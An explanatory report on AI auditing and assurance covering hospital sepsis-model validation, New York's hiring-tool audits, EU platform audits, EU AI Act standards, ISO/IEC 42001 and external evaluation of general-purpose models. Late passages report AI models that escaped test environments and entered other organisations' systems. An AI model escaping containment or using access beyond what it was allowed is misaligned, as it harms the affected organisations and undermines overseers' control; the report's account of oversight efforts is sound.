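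Bad results had no automatic consequence either. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version. Michigan's own hospital used that version for alerts until late 2024, when it switched to the second.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers only part of this. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not count as a device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and changes within the plan then need no new application. That would suit a model that every hospital retrains. Neither law requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients. Federal policy on health AI has shifted from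 limiting risk towards rapid development and use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*.

### The plan for assurance laboratories

If most hospitals cannot validate models themselves, an outside organisation could do it for them. In late 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test products before hospitals bought them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, a physician, spoke of about 30 laboratories, distributed to reflect the country's geography and population. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes what happened next, drawing partly on an unnamed executive who worked with the group.

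The Biden administration liked the idea. The FDA lacked the staff to examine every product, and the Department of Health and Human Services argued that public and private bodies should share the work because there were so many AI applications and local conditions had to be considered. Two senior federal officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members, then left in July 2024.

Critics objected to who would run the laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in health start-ups, was among those who argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would gain control over which rivals reached the market. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", Gizmodo reports. Start-ups also had reason to worry about their intellectual property if a laboratory was part of a university hospital that builds its own models. A different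 design could have addressed some of these objections.

In October 2024 about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met to discuss who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for a validation and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two of the laboratories would open by the end of the year.

Anderson now calls the concept a mistake and says it collapsed in early 2025. He says hospitals cared more about monitoring models already in use than about testing them before purchase. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI moved to recommending companies that sell monitoring and governance tools, which is a different service from independent testing. The best-known attack came in October 2025, when the deputy health secretary and the FDA commissioner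 wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the group. The timing suggests that the lack of a paying customer did at least as much damage as political opposition, though Anderson has an interest in presenting it that way.

One competent laboratory in such a network could have found the sepsis model's billing-code problem and leakage in 2018 on behalf of every customer, though Emory would still have needed its own data to arrive at its threshold of 37. Smaller efforts have taken on parts of this work. The American Heart Association is building a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate models for cardiovascular disease, and the company BeeKeeper AI tests vendors' heart-failure algorithms on records from two medical schools.

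## Audits required by law: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in the EU

The planned assurance laboratories for hospitals never found a paying customer, but a law can create customers by requiring audits. New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Under both laws, the audited company picks and pays the auditor. But the New York auditor has to calculate a ratio, which anyone with a spreadsheet could do, while the EU auditor has to judge, among much else, whether a platform has properly assessed and reduced its risks to society.

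### Which hiring tools New York covers

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, about a candidate for a job or promotion. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with a CV and an interview can therefore conclude that the law does not apply.

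An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee does not disqualify the auditor. The city does not license auditors or test their competence.

The employer must then publish the date of the audit and a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

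### The impact ratio

The measure at the centre of the audit is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,600 applicants, all of them Black or white, and selects 610 for interview. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
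|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 600 | 210 | 35% | 0.875 |
| White | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 600 | 210 | 35% | 0.875 |
| White men | 600 | 240 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.625 |

The ratios for sex and race look acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the ratios for combined groups of sex and race show that the whole difference falls on Black women. The city was right to require these combined ratios.

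Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance says employers need not act on the audit's results. In ISO/IEC's terms, the exercise is therefore closer to a test than an audit.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers and 45 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

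The ratio also does not measure whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in any large sample, but it would not help the employer find better workers. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair either, because one group may be more likely to hold a licence that the job requires. Someone would have to check whether the tool's criteria are related to the job, and the city does not require the auditor to do this. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, although federal law forbids discrimination on both grounds.

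The rules leave much of the practical work to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain periods of historical data if the published summary discloses this. The narrow requirements also encourage narrow audits, because an employer that wants an audit only to satisfy the rule has little reason to pay for a broader one. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the audit company Eticas.ai cut its broader method for finding bias down to the city's requirements and built software to automate the result. They list data reliability and the ratios themselves among the problems they met.

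### Why so few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them used a covered tool. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are in scope and do not have to publish that decision. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90 per cent had complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit does not show that an employer broke the law.

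Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had a strong reason to decide that its tool was out of scope, or to stop using it before it had to publish. This is the same problem as when a vendor runs 20 comparisons and shows the best one, except that here a legal definition affects which results are published.

Weak detection is a separate explanation, supported by the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those instances may not involve 17 different companies, and the staff could not always tell whether a tool was in scope. Still, the gap is hard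 to explain by the definition alone. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants who do not know that software screened them will not complain about it, so a department that relies on complaints is least likely to learn about employers that do not disclose their software.

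A public register of employers that use these tools would help with both problems, but the city has none. If employers had to register themselves, they would still have to decide whether the law covers their tools. Vendors know who their customers are, so requiring vendors to list them would probably work better.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Local Law 144 itself appears unchanged in 2026, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed it as current that November. Since December 2025, however, the state's Human Rights Law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, without proof of intent. An employer can defend itself by showing that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need. A poor impact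 ratio can therefore help a rejected applicant in court, even though the city doesn't require employers to act on it. This gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason not to publish the evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has directly prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about its use, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

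### What the EU asks of platform auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. They must explain decisions to remove content, handle complaints, protect minors and publish data about their moderation. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

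Platforms had long published reports about their own moderation, but outsiders could not verify them, and critics regarded them as public relations. Zornetta (2026) sees the audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act as one of the Act's most significant answers to the lack of verification. At least once a year, each large platform must hire an independent auditor at its own expense and give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", wording that matches accountants' term for the higher of the two levels they offer.

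The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform publishes the report and says how it will respond to the recommendations. The European Commission enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, but it bases fines on its own findings, so a negative audit does not trigger a penalty.

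Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting. The Commission's rules leave platforms to verify the competence and independence of the auditors they hire, and set out how to do it. While the Commission was still preparing those rules, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* who would audit the auditors.

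### What the auditors concluded

Most of the audits were negative. In the first round, published in late 2024, Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative reports for 18 of 19 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84 per cent, which would be 16 services. The two counts may treat reports without an overall opinion differently. In the second round, KPMG counted negative opinions for 19 of 23 services. Of the other four, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion from their auditors.

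Only 6 per cent of the opinions on individual duties were negative in the second round, down from 11 per cent. These figures are consistent with those for overall opinions if one failure is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative. A service judged on 50 duties, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative opinion, would have about a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one late notice from one with serious failings.

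KPMG's breakdown by duty is more informative. These are some of the second-round results, with rounding:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly of the decision on content they reported, and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
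| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Article 16(5) drew more negative opinions than any other duty. An auditor can check it by looking at when a message went out and whether it mentioned an appeal. Platforms are probably not much worse at sending such messages than at judging their own influence on elections. More likely, auditors give negative opinions where they can point to a missing message, and comments where they would have to argue about what the law means. New York avoided that difficulty by choosing a measure that needs almost no interpretation, but the measure reveals very little about the tool. Auditors have answered the EU's more important questions cautiously.

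KPMG reads the fall in negative opinions as steady improvement, though as one of the auditors it is partly assessing its own profession's work. It cites real changes, such as clearer information about how platforms recommend content. It also concedes that evidence that short-term fixes to content moderation will last is limited, and that the reports described testing methods inconsistently.

### Whose criteria?

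The Commission's rules require auditors to state the criteria they use for each duty, but leave them to work out those criteria themselves. Holznagel found that for its Facebook audit, EY mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

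For example, the Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold began at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel finds this lenient. An auditor who accepts Facebook's definition can verify that the company follows its own rule, but not that the rule meets the law. The audits still have some value, because without them the public would not have known the threshold.

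The auditors' caution is reasonable. Accountants don't have a judge's authority to interpret the law, and if EY and KPMG each decided what "frequently" means, the same conduct could pass at one platform and fail at another. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that, without clear standards, the results already depend on which firm does the audit. Holznagel replies that the Act itself is the criterion, so nobody can assess compliance without interpreting it, and that open disagreement between auditors would help settle its meaning. He is right about what the Act requires, but disagreement can settle the Act's meaning only if somebody with authority eventually resolves it, and the Commission has been slow to do so. The EU AI Act gives more of this interpretive work to standards bodies.

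Holznagel also criticises the testing, because he saw little sign that auditors had opened dummy accounts or sent in large numbers of reports to see how a platform responded. For one of Facebook's duties, EY described inspecting "a submission" and confirming that a receipt went out. The Act is largely about the effects of algorithms, but EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". A reader who knows only that the audit offers reasonable assurance could easily miss that exclusion.

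### Duties under investigation

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them. EY explained that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence, so EY could not be sure it had enough information. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

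The argument is weak, because an auditor can always imagine unseen evidence and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. One of the skipped provisions requires an accessible way to report illegal content. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's reporting tools broke the rules, and more than a year later it accepted Meta's promise to reduce the process to at most two clicks. The process had previously taken between 11 and 20 clicks, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. EY could have counted them without access to the Commission's files.

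FTI, by contrast, gave conclusions on duties under investigation in its audit of X, and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. FTI also applied published readability tests to X's terms and conditions, which shows that an auditor can make a vague requirement such as "plain, intelligible language" measurable.

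X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the duties required and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. BDO gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. Some audit regimes require companies to change auditors to protect independence, but nothing in the Act stopped X from replacing a critical auditor with one whose industry group advised against giving conclusions on the same questions.

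The Commission has shown that it can judge compliance with the broad duties. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to KPMG, Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, so published audits cannot have contributed much to the case.

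### Better criteria, and a chatbot to audit

The protection of minors is the clearest case of a regulator supplying the missing criteria. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what it expects, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In the third round, part of which was still unpublished on 1 December 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub can maintain its position as long as the Commission does not act.

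In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under these rules. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. OpenAI must now hire an auditor every year to decide whether it has properly assessed risks such as harm to users' mental wellbeing, and the auditor will use definitions supplied by OpenAI if it follows EY's practice at Facebook.

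## Standards and certification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, specialists are supposed to write the criteria before systems are assessed, whereas auditors under the Digital Services Act had to find their own. Legislators set broad requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical ones. A company that sells a high-risk system can then usually check it without an outside assessor.

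The Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others fall within eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and credit scoring, so a bank's consumer loan model would be high-risk.

### From legal requirement to presumption

Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems. They cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure.

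CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write the detailed standards at the European Commission's request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft, national members comment on it during the enquiry stage, and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks whether the finished standard reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

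That reference gives the standard its legal force. The European Commission explained in its request to the standards bodies that authorities presume a system built to the standard meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. If a standard required vendors to measure error rates separately for men and women, using at least 1,000 cases of each, a vendor that did so would not need to defend its sample size. An authority could still show that the system broke the law. Standards remain voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove by other means that it complies.

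The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, which takes one of two forms. In the first, called internal control, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does the assessment itself. In the second, the provider pays a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated, to examine its quality management and technical documentation.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
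|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and most other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

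Under the rule for biometrics, a company that sells face recognition must normally hire a notified body until harmonised standards cover all the requirements. After that, the company can assess itself, so completing the standards will lead to less independent checking.

For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. A sepsis model sold to European hospitals would normally count as a medical device that needs a notified body's approval, although that body would not test it on each hospital's patients. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps that option only for manufacturers that also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also moves machinery out of this system and instructs the Commission to add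 equivalent requirements to the machinery law.

### A CV-screening system, from classification to declaration

Suppose a company in Rotterdam sells software that reads CVs and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts systems that do only a minor task and do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. Scoring someone's likely performance at work is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. New York employers can avoid their city's audit by giving the score no more weight than an interview, but doing so would not exempt the software from the Act.

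A company that claims the exemption must record its assessment and enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise the company's reasons there, which makes a doubtful claim harder for outsiders to spot. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on where the high-risk category begins.

The Rotterdam company next works through the requirements. It checks whether its training CVs represent the people who will apply, and whether the scores disadvantage some of them. To test for ethnic bias it may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The Omnibus lets the company use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, but the company must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The company also builds in automatic logging, writes instructions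 for employers and makes sure that a recruiter can override a score.

Internal control consists of three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. It must keep the declaration for ten years. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

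The company does not have to show the evidence to any outsider before its product scores the first applicant. Authorities can later demand the file, order the company to correct or withdraw the product, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if they first suspect something is wrong. The EU's duties cover far more than New York's ratio, but unlike New York, the EU does not require employers to publish a result.

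The start date also leaves a large gap because, according to the European Union, the duties do not apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same system. Vendors therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid large improvements, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

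### One standard finished, the others in draft

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work, so the Rotterdam company can use it for the first of its three checks. However, it sets no threshold for bias or inaccuracy in a score.

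Drafts on other subjects went out for enquiry in May 2026, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* on logging, and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity.

| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | – | – | July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | – | May 2026 | – |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
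| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 |

The logging draft reached its enquiry about 15 months late, and the cybersecurity draft about eight months late. Even without further delays, the current timetable leaves little slack. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology rules, gives 12 July as the date EN 18286 is adopted and 14 October, 94 days later, as the date it applies as a harmonised standard. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and also takes 94 days, it will become usable on 1 September, three months before the duties begin.

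CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. JTC 21 then deals with any comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults. Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 standards published by JTC 21 and 35 in development, though many of them do not give a presumption of conformity.

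There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. Defining "appropriate" accuracy in a standard involves political choices as well as engineering ones. A complaint about the process has reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

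The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and companies faced higher costs than expected because they had to interpret the requirements without help. These reasons better support the claim that complying without standards was costly than the claim that it was infeasible, since the Rotterdam company could have kept logs and checked its training data without a standard. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies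 will have to rely on the Act itself and whatever guidance the Commission has issued.

The Omnibus added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body may assess, such as systems that process images or use generative AI. A body that already certifies medical devices can assess the AI in them if its existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. But it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties start. To save work, a body can apply under both laws at once where the product law allows it.

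Biometric systems are more likely to face a shortage of assessors. Obligations for these systems begin eight months earlier, and no established product law provides bodies that can do the work in the meantime. If neither the standards nor enough notified bodies are ready by December 2027, a face recognition vendor could have a compliant product but no way to get it assessed.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

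Companies that want a certificate sooner can get one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A certified company has an AI policy and people responsible for it, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, for example on data quality and information for users. The company decides which it needs and justifies any it leaves out.

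The certifier examines the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certifier does not measure how well a model performs. If the Rotterdam company sets a limit on wrongly rejected applicants, monitors the software against that limit and responds when the software exceeds it, the company can pass, even if another firm would consider the limit far too high.

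Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate. In 2026 it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. These incidents are compatible with certification, because a good management system should lead a company to look for them and fix the faulty test setup, but it cannot guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

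Customers also need to know whether the certifier was competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all certifiers of management systems, which among other things bars them from certifying a system they have recently advised on. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team must understand both AI and auditing, and the certifier must allow enough time for the size of the company and the complexity of its AI. National accreditation bodies can use both standards to decide which certifiers to recognise.

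This partly answers Shea Brown's complaint that clients cannot tell which AI assurance firms can do the job, but it covers only audits of management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 is harmonised, but it is also about how a company works. The international specification for testing the product itself, 42119-3 on verification and validation, is still a draft.

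### When general-purpose models need an external evaluator

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude follow separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In 2025 a voluntary code of practice took the place of the missing standards. Companies can rely on the code to show that they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

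A company that has signed the chapter must assess a model's systemic risks before release, including its potential to help with weapons or cyber-attacks and the risk that people lose control of it. The company's own staff must test the model, and so must qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions.

The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The company must also not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model could qualify, unless it was much better at hacking. The company makes this judgement itself, using what the chapter calls "light-weight" benchmarks. It may disregard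 minor gains in capability that it thinks do not raise the risk, though a series of such gains could add up to a considerable one.

The second exception is for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Early in the drafting, the think tank interface had asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search (interface's *Position Statement*). The chapter largely follows this proposal but adds the broader exception for similar models.

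The chapter is unusually specific about evaluators' working conditions. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for testing. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, but the company still chooses the evaluator.

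### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

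In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was studying their replies. The office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. She told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

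Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their models and try to make them misbehave. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, allow this testing to be internal or external. Virkkunen described external testing as an obligation under the Act for very capable models, which goes further than the Act's wording. The firmer rule on external testing comes from the code. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that good internal tests are enough, and the AI Office has not yet published a decision that settles the point.

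It is also unclear whether the Act applies to accidents during testing. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so some experts think it does not cover the model escapes, Hardwareluxx reports. A Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. When Hardwareluxx published its report, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

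If a company's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, but it appears not to have done so yet. In September the Commission was still building secure test environments for such evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office may also be short of staff, and the chairs of the code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Until it can run its own tests, the AI Office depends on what companies and their chosen evaluators tell it.

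The AI Office has begun to define who counts as a suitable evaluator. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial, managerial and operational independence from the developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports both support for the idea and concerns about it. In November, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include who should grade these evaluators and when a developer may redact their reports.

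The Omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the first point of entry for AI systems that are very large search engines or are built into one, so for ChatGPT those audits will come first. An auditor who avoids a conclusion on systemic risk, as several did in the first rounds, would give the AI Office little to start from.

### The UK's plan to certify people first

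The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it has to make voluntary assurance worth buying. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which weighed three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying the professionals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms.

The department considered professional certification the most promising of the three options. The other two depend more on agreed standards for assessing AI systems, and accreditation can be expensive for small firms. A register of qualified people could begin with requirements for skills and ethics while assessment methods are still changing. Assessors who signed a misleading report would also risk losing their registration. But even a well-qualified assessor needs criteria to assess against, and may work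 for a firm that wants to keep its client.

The roadmap set out plans for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need from their clients. It also included £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. These steps prepare for a certification scheme but do not launch one, and they don't yet help customers choose which assessor to hire.

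### Waiting for standards, or starting without them

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that assessors of advanced models design their studies differently because they lack technical standards. Two evaluators can then reach different conclusions about the same model, and nobody can tell whether the model or the method explains the difference. The Forum's members would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the EU's platform audits support its point, since auditors there were most hesitant where the criteria were vague. A company that builds its compliance around one interpretation may have to pay to redo the work when the official standard adopts another. A bad measure adopted early can also persist, as New York's ratio has.

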